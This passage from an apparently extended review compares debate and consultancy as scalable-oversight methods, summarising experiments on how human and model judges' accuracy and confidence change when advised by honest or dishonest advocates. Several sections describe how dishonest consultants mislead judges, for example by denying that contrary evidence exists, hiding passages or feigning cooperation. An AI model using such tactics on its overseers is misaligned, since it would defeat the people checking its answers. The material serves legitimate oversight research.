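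The order of the sessions also favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the experimenters then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their first answers in the debates were hardly better than those in the consultancies, so the selection did not bring in people who knew much more about COVID-19. It may still have favoured people who are good at weighing arguments, which first answers don't measure. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would have removed the effect of selection, though not of practice. Rahman and colleagues instead compare the debates with the consultancies of all 68.

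### Judges who were sure and judges who were not

Judges' initial confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. First answers with a confidence rating above 70 were correct 69% of the time, and the rest 55% of the time. The table shows how judges did, grouped by their first rating. Its session counts and initial accuracy figures are calculated from the rates that Rahman and colleagues published.

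| First rating | Debates | Accuracy before and after | Consultancies | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 60 | 57% → 77% | 55 | 49% → 56% |
| 40 to 70 | 159 | 56% → 67% | 158 | 55% → 56% |
| 70 to 100 | 229 | 70% → 71% | 235 | 69% → 63% |

Debate mostly helped judges who were unsure. Across all debates, judges finished with 31 more correct answers than they started with. Confident judges, whose first rating was above 70, accounted for half of the sessions but only two of those additional correct answers. They were wrong 30% of the time at the start and 29% at the end. In consultancies, confident judges finished with fewer correct answers than they started with because they abandoned 27% of their initially correct answers, compared with 13% in debates.

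Many judges who started with a wrong answer kept it. Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream judges who stayed wrong became more confident, by an average of 20.0 points after a consultancy and 9.9 points after a debate. The difference is statistically significant, though each average rests on fewer than 50 sessions. In 39 of the 48 consultancies, the consultant argued for the judge's mistaken answer, so the judge heard only arguments in its favor. Confidence rose after debates even though one advocate always argued for the correct answer.

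Debate raised the confidence of judges who were right more than consultancy did. Sceptics who kept a right answer gained 16.7 points of confidence after a debate and 10.4 after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues combine such changes into one measure, which counts confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A judge who moves from a wrong answer with confidence 60 to a right one with confidence 70 gains 130 points. On average, debate moved mainstream judges 15.3 points towards the truth and sceptics 14.6. Consultancy moved mainstream judges 12.6 points away from the truth and sceptics 6.9 points towards it, though the change for sceptics could be due to chance.

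In a later version, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change. The first version had used only language models to judge these claims. The later abstract reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The gap for COVID-19 was 10 points, so the gap for climate was presumably about 4. The abstract also reports better calibration under debate for both subjects, but gives no figures. If the 4 points compare final accuracy, as the 10 do, a difference in starting accuracy like the one for COVID-19 could account for nearly half of them.

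### Ten science topics, one session each

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have only weak opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, including nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example, that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The experimenters kept the numbers of participants who chose correctly and incorrectly roughly equal.

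The participant then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded research into such flights and gave up when they proved unviable. After three rounds of argument, the participant answered again.

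The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. They had no hidden text to quote from, and their advantage was knowing more about the topics than the participants. Each participant took part in only one session, so learning could not carry over between sessions. The experimenters recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The table covers the three conditions in which people judged alone. In the last condition, judges read a debate on one pair of statements and then answered about a different pair on the same topic.

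| Condition | Judges | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53.1 → 57.1 |

In the debates where judges answered the same question twice, 19 judges corrected a mistake and four abandoned a right answer, a difference that remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In the consultancies, 16 corrected a mistake and 18 abandoned a right answer, so accuracy barely changed. Average confidence still rose by 16 points, more than in either debate condition, which supports Carro and colleagues' claim that consultancy increased confidence without improving accuracy. The consultancy judges who had also got the general statement wrong did worst, finishing with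 an average confidence of 74 and an accuracy of 34%.

Carro and colleagues report no ECE or Brier score. If the judges' confidence ratings are read as percentages, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 6 points before the consultancies and by 25 points afterwards. For debates on the same question, the gap shrank from 17 points to 10. Judges were therefore still overconfident after a debate. This was especially true of those who had got the general statement wrong, who finished with 70% confidence and 44% accuracy.

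The design may have exaggerated the contrast, because consultancy judges exchanged messages with the consultant while debate judges only read a finished transcript. Conversation may raise confidence by itself. Other participants in the same experiment discussed a debate with one another for three to ten minutes after reading it. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 during the discussion, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Some of the 16-point rise in the consultancies could therefore come from talking to someone, whatever that person argued. An interactive debate condition would have separated the effect of conversation from the effect of the arguments.

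The different starting points also complicate the accuracy result. Judges who read a debate on the same question began at 41.3%, worse than guessing, while consultancy judges began at 51.3%. Their final accuracies differ by only nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups of 80 to 90 people. The debate judges also had more mistakes to correct because they started lower. If they had begun at 51.3% and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have gained about 12 points instead of 16.

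### Accepting only the confident verdicts

Carro and colleagues then tested whether they could use confidence to identify the reliable verdicts. They pooled the judges who had read a debate alone with participants from the discussion groups, using the answers those participants gave after the debate but before any discussion. Of the pooled judgments, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85.

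Coverage fell to 27.6% at the higher threshold, the only one with reported coverage. The percentages are consistent with a pool of about 217 judgments, including 60 with a confidence of 85 or more, 45 of which were right. With so few judgments, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%, and the one-point difference between the two thresholds means little. An overseer who accepted only these verdicts would have rejected nearly three quarters of the total and still been wrong on a quarter of those accepted.

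The judgments below 85 were right 56% of the time. Using only the split at 85, the type-2 AUROC is about 0.58, compared with 0.68 for a similar split of the static debates that Khan and colleagues ran on hidden texts.

Carro and colleagues present this result as a sign that confidence after a debate is a useful signal of correctness. However, they do not report selective accuracy for consultancy, so it is unclear whether debate made the signal any stronger than consultancy did. Consultancy judges were more confident on average, and more of them may have passed any given threshold, but it is unknown whether those judges were right more often than the rest.

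Carro and colleagues do not report the accuracy gap between confident judges and the rest for the judges' first answers, although they collected the ratings needed to calculate it. That figure would show how much of the gap existed before the debate. The COVID-19 sessions suggest that it could be a large part, since confident judges there were already 14 points more accurate than the rest before reading any arguments. The gap among Carro and colleagues' judges after a debate was only slightly wider, at 19 points, though the confidence thresholds and topics differ.

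Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 33 and 47. Weighting therefore produced a net gain of two correct groups both before and after the debate, so the debate did not make the weights more useful. Nearly all of the improvement came from judges changing their answers.

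### The same pattern in both experiments

Rahman and colleagues recruited people with strong views on a subject that had affected their lives, and they ran enough sessions to compare several kinds of judge. But each debate judge contributed about nine sessions, so one person who was always sure and often wrong would count about nine times. Carro and colleagues avoided this by using each person once, but their groups were small. Their topics also drew weaker opinions, their advocates were more capable models, and they wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. The ratings from both experiments are hard to compare with the probabilities from the hidden-text experiments.

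Despite these differences, judges changed their minds in much the same way. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Experiment and protocol | Right answers that judges abandoned | Wrong answers that judges corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
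| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did, but judges in consultancies abandoned two to four times as many of their right answers as judges in debates. This is probably because a consultant arguing for the wrong side can talk a judge out of a right answer unopposed, whereas in a debate someone always defends it. Rahman and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts fits this explanation. Two language models rated the advocates' tactics, and in both sets of ratings debaters countered with conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants.

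The experiments seem to disagree about which judges benefit most from debate because they make different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, and say that debate did most for mainstream judges, because consultancy harmed them. Carro and colleagues compare each judge's answers before and after the debate. In their experiment, judges who began with a mistaken general belief gained 24 points, against 9 for the others, but they also had the most to gain, since they were right only 20% of the time at first. The two papers' categories of judge don't match either. Mainstream judges' first answers about COVID-19 were right 64% of the time and sceptics' 61%, so a judge's general outlook was a poor guide to whether they were right on a particular claim.

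## Human judges advised by a single advocate

The consultant defends the right answer in half of all consultancy sessions and a wrong answer in the other half. People are much better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't show how much a judge's calibration depends on how often the consultant is right, which the experimenters choose.

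### Honest and dishonest consultants

Michael and colleagues call a consultant honest if the assigned answer is correct and dishonest if it is wrong. In their experiment, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges of human consultants were right in 74% of the 96 sessions. If those sessions were split evenly between honest and dishonest consultants, judges accepted about 88% of the honest consultants' answers. If chance made the split 52 to 44 in either direction, they accepted between 86% and 91%.

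With GPT-4 as the consultant, the pattern reversed. Judges were right in 87% of sessions when the model was dishonest and 74% when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie, or a good argument for the other side, reveals that a model is dishonest, whereas a judge who has caught no lie may still doubt an honest model. With about 38 sessions of each kind, chance could produce a gap of this size. Judges' skill also varied more with GPT-4 consultants than in any other condition, so some judges may have been better at detecting the model's dishonesty.

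Khan and colleagues used a more persuasive consultant, GPT-4-Turbo with its 16 drafts. They attribute the low accuracy of consultancy to consultants that argued for the wrong answer. They give the same explanation for why judges' accuracy and Brier scores varied more from person to person in consultancies than in debates. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges varied about as much as in debates. In a separate test with weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was right.

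Judges in this experiment were slightly less confident after consultancies than after debates. Their worse Brier scores under consultancy therefore came from more mistakes, not from a general rise in confidence like the one Carro and colleagues found.

### Evidence the judge never sees

Judges in consultancies most often erred because they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues analysed. In another 14% of Khan and colleagues' cases, the judge agreed with an incorrect consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

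A judge who can't read the story may ask the consultant whether anything in it supports the other answer. The judge can't tell from a "no" alone whether the consultant is honest, because a dishonest consultant could say the same thing to hide evidence.

In their review meetings, the participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment worked out tactics for both roles. A dishonest consultant could deny that contrary evidence existed, or pretend to cooperate with a suspicious judge. Judges learned to ask for longer versions of quotations, to request passages from parts of the story that the consultant had skipped, and to propose a rival account for the consultant to disprove. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in human debates. Judges in consultancies saw more of the story but did worse, presumably because the consultant chose which parts they saw.

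A little arithmetic shows how much confidence a judge can justify. Suppose that half of the consultants are honest, that honest consultants never have contrary evidence to show, and that a share *q* of dishonest consultants manage to hide all of theirs. For a judge who has seen no contrary evidence, the chance that the consultant is honest is:

Justified confidence = 1 / (1 + q)

If 40% of dishonest consultants succeed, the judge can justify 71% confidence. If all of them succeed, the judge can justify only 50%, however good the visible case looks. Confidence of 95% is justified only if no more than about one in 20 dishonest consultants succeeds. A judge who considers the quality of the quotations, but not how the consultant selected them, will usually be more confident than is justified. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce passages the consultant left out, so the judge can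 infer more when none appear.

### When the consultant shares the judge's opinion

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges had already given an answer, which a consultant could support or oppose. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy for each combination of initial answer (right or wrong) and consultant position. All judges in the first and last rows of the table began with the right answer, and all those in the middle rows began with the wrong one.

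| What the consultant argued for | Sessions | Right afterwards, all judges | Mainstream judges | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answer, which was right | 135 | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| The judge's own answer, which was wrong | 90 | 19% | 9% | 28% |
| The other answer, which was right | 83 | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| The other answer, which was wrong | 140 | 49% | 40% | 61% |

With the rows combined, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% for judges with an honest consultant and fell from 61% to 37% for judges with a dishonest one. Consultants strongly influenced these judges in whichever direction the experimenters had assigned. The two effects nearly cancel, so accuracy over all the consultancies barely changed.

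Rahman and colleagues conclude that a consultant's agreement often reinforces a judge's belief and that disagreement often provokes resistance. The counts support the first claim, since judges kept their answer in 86% of the sessions in which the consultant agreed with them. The evidence for resistance is weaker, since judges switched in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant argued against their answer, including about half of those in which their original answer was right.

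The breakdown also helps explain why consultancy harmed mainstream judges and helped sceptics. The two groups accepted honest consultants' answers at similar rates (86% for mainstream judges, 82% for sceptics), but mainstream judges accepted 71% of dishonest consultants' answers and sceptics only 53%. The sceptics' advantage came almost entirely from rejecting bad advice. The breakdown doesn't cover confidence, so it can't show whether judges were less sure when they followed a dishonest consultant than when they followed an honest one.

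### The same judge with better advisers

Nobody would deploy an adviser that is wrong half the time, and the even split affects what a judge's confidence is worth. If *h* is the share of consultants who are honest, and judges accept a share *a* of honest consultants' answers and a share *d* of dishonest consultants' answers, then:

Share of accepted answers that are right = h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × d)

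This example uses the rates for Michael and colleagues' human consultants, where *a* is 88% and *d* is 40%, and assumes that judges behave the same way whatever the mix.

| | Half of consultants honest | Nine in ten honest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are right | 69% | 95% |
| Rejections that are right | 83% | 36% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 50% | 90% |

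Suppose the judge states 85% confidence in every accepted answer. If half of the consultants are honest, the judge is overconfident by 16 points. If nine in ten are honest, and the judge responds to the same arguments in the same way, the judge is underconfident by 10 points.

If this judge also states 85% confidence in every rejection, the pooled result in the nine-in-ten case looks well calibrated, since average confidence and accuracy are both 85% and the expected calibration error is about zero. But the judge is 10 points underconfident about accepted answers and 49 points overconfident about rejections, and the two errors cancel within the bin. The judge is also less accurate than someone who accepts everything. With these rates, rejecting an unconvincing consultant improves accuracy only if fewer than five in six consultants are honest.

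Real judges who knew that their adviser was usually right would probably accept more claims, both true and false, so the numbers in the nine-in-ten column are only illustrative. But calibration error generally depends on how often the adviser is right. Michael and colleagues measured an error of 0.17 for human consultancy when consultants were wrong half the time, so that figure can't be carried over to an assistant that is wrong more or less often.

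### Advisers who choose their own answer

In open consultancy, the adviser picks which side to argue, which is closer to how people use AI assistants. Roger's post proposing it contains toy models and predictions but no experiment, so it has no data on judges' confidence. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy with a consultant trained by reinforcement learning would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

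According to *Open consultancy*, the judge should score each argument during training as if someone had assigned the consultant's side at random, even though the consultant chose it. Otherwise a judge who had learned to trust a reliable consultant would give every argument the maximum score, and the consultant would learn nothing from the scores. A judge who followed this rule perfectly would look underconfident if the consultant was usually right, so a score that works well as a reward can be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

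In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments suggested that human judges might find it harder to stay calibrated if the advisers being compared differed in accuracy to begin with. A later reply expressed doubt that judges' calibration mattered, as long as their yes-or-no verdicts were accurate.

In an early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people talk freely with an unreliable language model that had no assigned side. Participants answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, or 100 from QuALITY with five minutes per question. With the model's help they scored up to 36 points higher than they had alone, and about 10 points higher than the model alone. The results come from four participants per task, because the experimenters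 excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without help. Bowman and colleagues wanted participants to reach answers they could be justifiably confident in, but their headline results concern accuracy.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the others. This would beat either the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating an argument, but it would stop working once models knew everything their users knew. The lower accuracy in longer conversations may have another cause, though, since people probably talk for longer about harder questions.

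### Confidence in an adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, because few participants would know the answers. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They also recorded confidence as a probability before and after the advice, which makes these the most informative experiments on confidence under open consultancy with human judges.

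In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. For each question, they gave an answer and a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The experimenters chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of each person's four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's direct answers (p = 0.007).

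The typical probability participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The answer was right 75% of the time, so they were somewhat overconfident in it. In a consultancy where the model argues for the wrong answer half the time, 81% would have been far too high. Participants did learn something from the conversations, which on average multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

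Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that searching for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose mistakes were consistent.

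The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the internet, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability three times: at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

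The list didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and suggest that participants treated support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. The research still had some value, because participants' confidence rose more when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

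Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Reading GPT-4's answer and then researching the question was therefore no more accurate than doing either alone. Accuracy varied much more among these ten than among the main participants. Two of them got 88% and 90%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to settle much, but this difference in spread is what one would expect if most of the main participants had largely adopted GPT-4's answers.

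Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Debate had beaten consultancy in which the adviser argued for the correct answer half the time, but that is easier to beat than consultancy with an adviser who is usually right.

### Explanations for one side and for both

People showed similar deference in a fact-checking experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be misleading. Some workers saw only the claim, and others also saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, which raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. When ChatGPT's verdict was right, as it was for 78% of the claims, workers who read it were right 87% of the time. When it was wrong, they were right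 35% of the time, compared with 49% for workers who saw only the claim.

The table lists these results beside the earlier ones. The last two columns are calculated with the same formula as before, and several acceptance rates are calculated from published accuracies.

| Experiment | Adviser | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted advice right, if half is right | Accepted advice right, if nine in ten is right |
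|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 88% | 40% | 69% | 95% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 85% | 98% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 84% | 63% | 57% | 92% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5 | 82% | 63% | 57% | 92% |
| Si and colleagues | ChatGPT | 87% | 65% | 57% | 92% |

Three experiments on factual questions gave almost the same rates, though their advisers and participants differed. In all three, a judge's acceptance was weak evidence that the advice was right. Judges did better on questions about texts hidden from them, perhaps because they could ask for quotations that software had checked and, in Michael and colleagues' sessions, question the consultant for as long as they liked.

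Some caution is needed with the last two rows because the advisers chose their own answers and tended to make mistakes on harder questions. Workers with no help were right on 61% of the claims that ChatGPT got right and 49% of those it got wrong, so some of the 65% who followed bad advice would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Assigning the consultant's side at random avoids this problem because honest and dishonest consultants then defend answers to equally hard questions.

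Si and colleagues also showed workers two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, without ChatGPT's own verdict. This is close to a debate with a single round and no rebuttals. Seeing both sides reduced workers' reliance on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than people who read Wikipedia passages instead. Workers rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, which can't be read as a probability. The study's main findings concern accuracy and speed.

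Recchia and colleagues tested how reading arguments for both answers affects the probabilities people state. Half of their first group of participants read a model-written argument for each answer before their conversation with GPT-3.5. These participants moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. They were right 73% of the time overall, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329 (p = 0.006).

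Both scores look too high for the usual formula. At 69% accuracy, a judge who was no surer of wrong answers than of right ones would score at most 0.31. The scores may add up the error on both labels, in which case they would be half as large on the usual scale, at 0.188 and 0.165. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the scores themselves.

The worse score among participants who had read both sides makes sense because the model was right on three questions out of four. Participants who had seen only the model's side deferred to it with high confidence, which raised their scores when it was right. Those who had read both sides were generally more cautious about its answers, including the right ones. Recchia and colleagues add that the difference might not appear if the model were wrong more often.

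## Language models as judges

Human verdicts are slow to collect. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of annotators' time, and training a model through debate would take far more verdicts than they collected. Most experimenters therefore use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the advocates. Model judges, like people, have generally been right more often after debates than after consultancies when the advocates could read a text that the judge could not. However, model judges' confidence has been a poorer guide to whether they were right than people's confidence. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident about the same debates that had left people cautious, and Claude Sonnet 4's confidence depended more on its initial belief than on whether its answer was right.

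### Two ways to get a confidence from a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the experimenter asks the judge to reply only with A or B, the probabilities of those two tokens show which way the model leans. Other tokens take up a little of the probability, so the experimenter rescales the two to add up to 100%:

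Confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Khan and colleagues calculated the judge's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers. A judge that gave 0.90 to A and 0.06 to B was 94% confident in A, because 0.90 is 94% of the sum of the two. Carro and colleagues instead asked the judge to write which of two statements was correct and how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

A judge's token probability for an answer is the chance that it will give that answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is right. A model that always makes the same mistake gives the wrong answer a probability near 100%. The fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chat assistant may also make these probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. Khan and colleagues thought that the version of GPT-4 without this fine-tuning would have been better calibrated, but they could not use it because it always chose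 answer A. Written reasoning can have a similar effect. If the judge first writes a paragraph favouring B, it will almost certainly answer "B", however weak the paragraph was.

A confidence score that a model writes out is generated text. The model may favour round figures such as 85 or 90, and the score need not match the token probabilities. Neither measure is a usable probability until someone has compared it with a record of right and wrong answers.

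Arnesen and colleagues tried both methods with GPT-4-Turbo. The model's written probabilities were overconfident, and its token probabilities clustered at the extremes. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,611 transcripts from the human-judge experiments, slightly more than half of them debates, to produce the human judge's verdict and a confidence between 50% and 100%. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts. Its best calibrated figure was the token probability of the debater's name, even though it had been trained to write its confidence.

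A likely reason is that training on verdicts moves the probability the model gives each debater's name towards the share of similar transcripts in which people chose that debater. This probability then estimates how often a human judge would side with the debater, which is close to accuracy only when human judges are usually right. About 10% of the verdicts in the training data were wrong.

### GPT-4-Turbo reading the same transcripts as people

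Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that their human judges had seen, which makes theirs the most direct comparison between human and model judges. The model was less accurate than the human judges under every protocol.

| What the judge saw | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The model's confidence, taken from its token probabilities, was higher than its accuracy in static and interactive debate and in both forms of consultancy. Human judges were underconfident after the same debates, though the interface capped their confidence at 95%, while the model's token probabilities could approach 100%.

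Debate still made the model's confidence more useful. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts above a confidence threshold, accuracy was higher for debate than for consultancy at every level of coverage. But raising the threshold helped much less than it had for human judges. Even the few verdicts the model was most confident in were not very accurate, especially after consultancies.

The model was somewhat better calibrated on interactive debates than on static ones. Khan and colleagues suspect this is because the interactive transcripts contained the human judge's questions. These often revealed which side the judge favoured, and the experimenters removed the last one when they used similar transcripts to fine-tune another judge.

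Khan and colleagues also tested the model's confidence by showing it each transcript twice, with answers A and B swapped the second time, which should not affect the verdict. A judge that reverses its verdict after the swap has no real preference, so its confidence should be close to 50%. Average confidence was lower in these cases, but in 25% of cases the model reversed its verdict and was still more than 98% confident. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but this is probably 25% of the reversed verdicts rather than of all verdicts.

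The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, penalizes these reversals heavily. One of the two verdicts must be wrong, and if both are given at 98% confidence, the wrong one scores 0.96 and the right one almost 0. Their average is 0.48, nearly twice the 0.25 that a judge gets by saying 50%. An experimenter can remove this part of the overconfidence by running the judge in both orders and averaging the probabilities, which would turn each such pair into a verdict at about 50%.

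Repeated verdicts in the same order helped less. Taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised its accuracy in debate by about four percentage points, removing 19% of its errors, while pooling human judges had removed more than half of the human judges' errors. Copies of one model reading the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes, whereas each human group consisted of different people who had read different transcripts. In consultancy, voting lowered the model's accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

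### One case at a time or two together

Model judges do badly in consultancy partly because they tend to agree with the consultant. Before fine-tuning, Arnesen and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must also have accepted at least 44% of the wrong ones. With the strongest consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed more than 90% of the time, so it must have accepted at least 80% of the wrong answers.

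Arnesen and colleagues tested how much of debate's advantage comes from correcting this kind of bias. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as debaters and consultants, and had the fine-tuned judge decide 433 questions about hidden stories. Besides debate, they tested single consultancy, ensembled consultancy (which averages the judge's separate scores for two one-sided cases) and double consultancy (which shows the judge both cases together). The accuracies below are averaged over all stages of the advocates' training.

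| Protocol | Accuracy | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 4 points |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 3 points |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points |

The gain from averaging is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a judge is too willing to agree, and gives 85% to the right answer after reading the case for it and 70% to the wrong answer after reading the case for that. In single consultancy, the judge accepts both. It is right half the time, with an average confidence of 77.5%. Averaging the two scores gives:

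Confidence in the right answer = ½ × [0.85 + (1 − 0.70)] = 57.5%

The judge now picks the right answer, with modest confidence. It chooses whichever case scored higher, so a bias that raises both scores equally does not change the verdict. Averaging can also correct overconfidence, because a judge that finds both cases almost equally convincing ends up near 50%. It cannot correct a bias towards the wrong side, so the judge will still choose the wrong answer if the case for it is more persuasive.

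When the judge reads both cases together, its tendency to agree no longer favors either answer, because both advocates want its agreement. The judge can also compare the cases directly, and may notice that one advocate quotes the story on the disputed point while the other only makes an assertion. Reading the cases together added another three points.

Judges were only two points more accurate with debate than with double consultancy, and rebuttals may not account for all of that difference. Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants to win without an opponent, and the consultants learned to quote less while the debaters learned to quote more. Some of the difference could therefore come from better opening speeches. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, which have no rebuttals, as after two-turn debates.

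Question difficulty also mattered. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easy if an early version of their debater chose the right answer when allowed to pick a side, as it did 66% of the time. On these questions, debate and double consultancy were about equally accurate, at 82.5% and 82.2%. On the rest, debate led 65.7% to 62.0%, so its advantage over double consultancy seems to be concentrated in the harder questions. These results cover only accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues checked the judge's calibration when they built it, but a judge that is well calibrated on one protocol's transcripts may not be on another's.

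### Judges that can see the whole problem

In the experiments described so far, the advocates had a text that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues also tested questions on which the judge and advocates had the same information and differed only in ability. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three had texts hidden from the judge, five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main advocate, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

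Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge, but on the other tasks it gave a small advantage or none, even with judges weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training has prepared models to answer questions directly but not to weigh debates, so these results may reflect the judges as much as the protocol.

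"On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs" measures judges' accuracy, but its results also bear on confidence. In open consultancy, where the consultant chose which answer to argue for, the judge was equally convinced whether or not that answer was right. The judge's agreement therefore provided no evidence about the answer, and the justified confidence in an accepted answer was the consultant's own accuracy. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often than in open consultancy and wrong answers much less often, so its agreement did provide evidence that the answer was right.

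In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps. A proposer solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge, who could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. The judges gave verdicts without confidence scores. Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, then averages the two results.

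They also read samples of the transcripts to see whether judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves or only summarised what the advocates wrote.

| Advocates and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain from debate | Judge checked the solution: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.14 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +0.14 | 88% → 91% |
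| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +0.16 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.01 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.00 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that gained from debate, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking the work. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to summarise. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking explains the gain. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model reduced the gain from 0.14 to 0.03, because the stronger judge did better after consultancies but no better after debates. This supports the idea that the critic mainly supplies a judgment that the weaker judge could not make alone.

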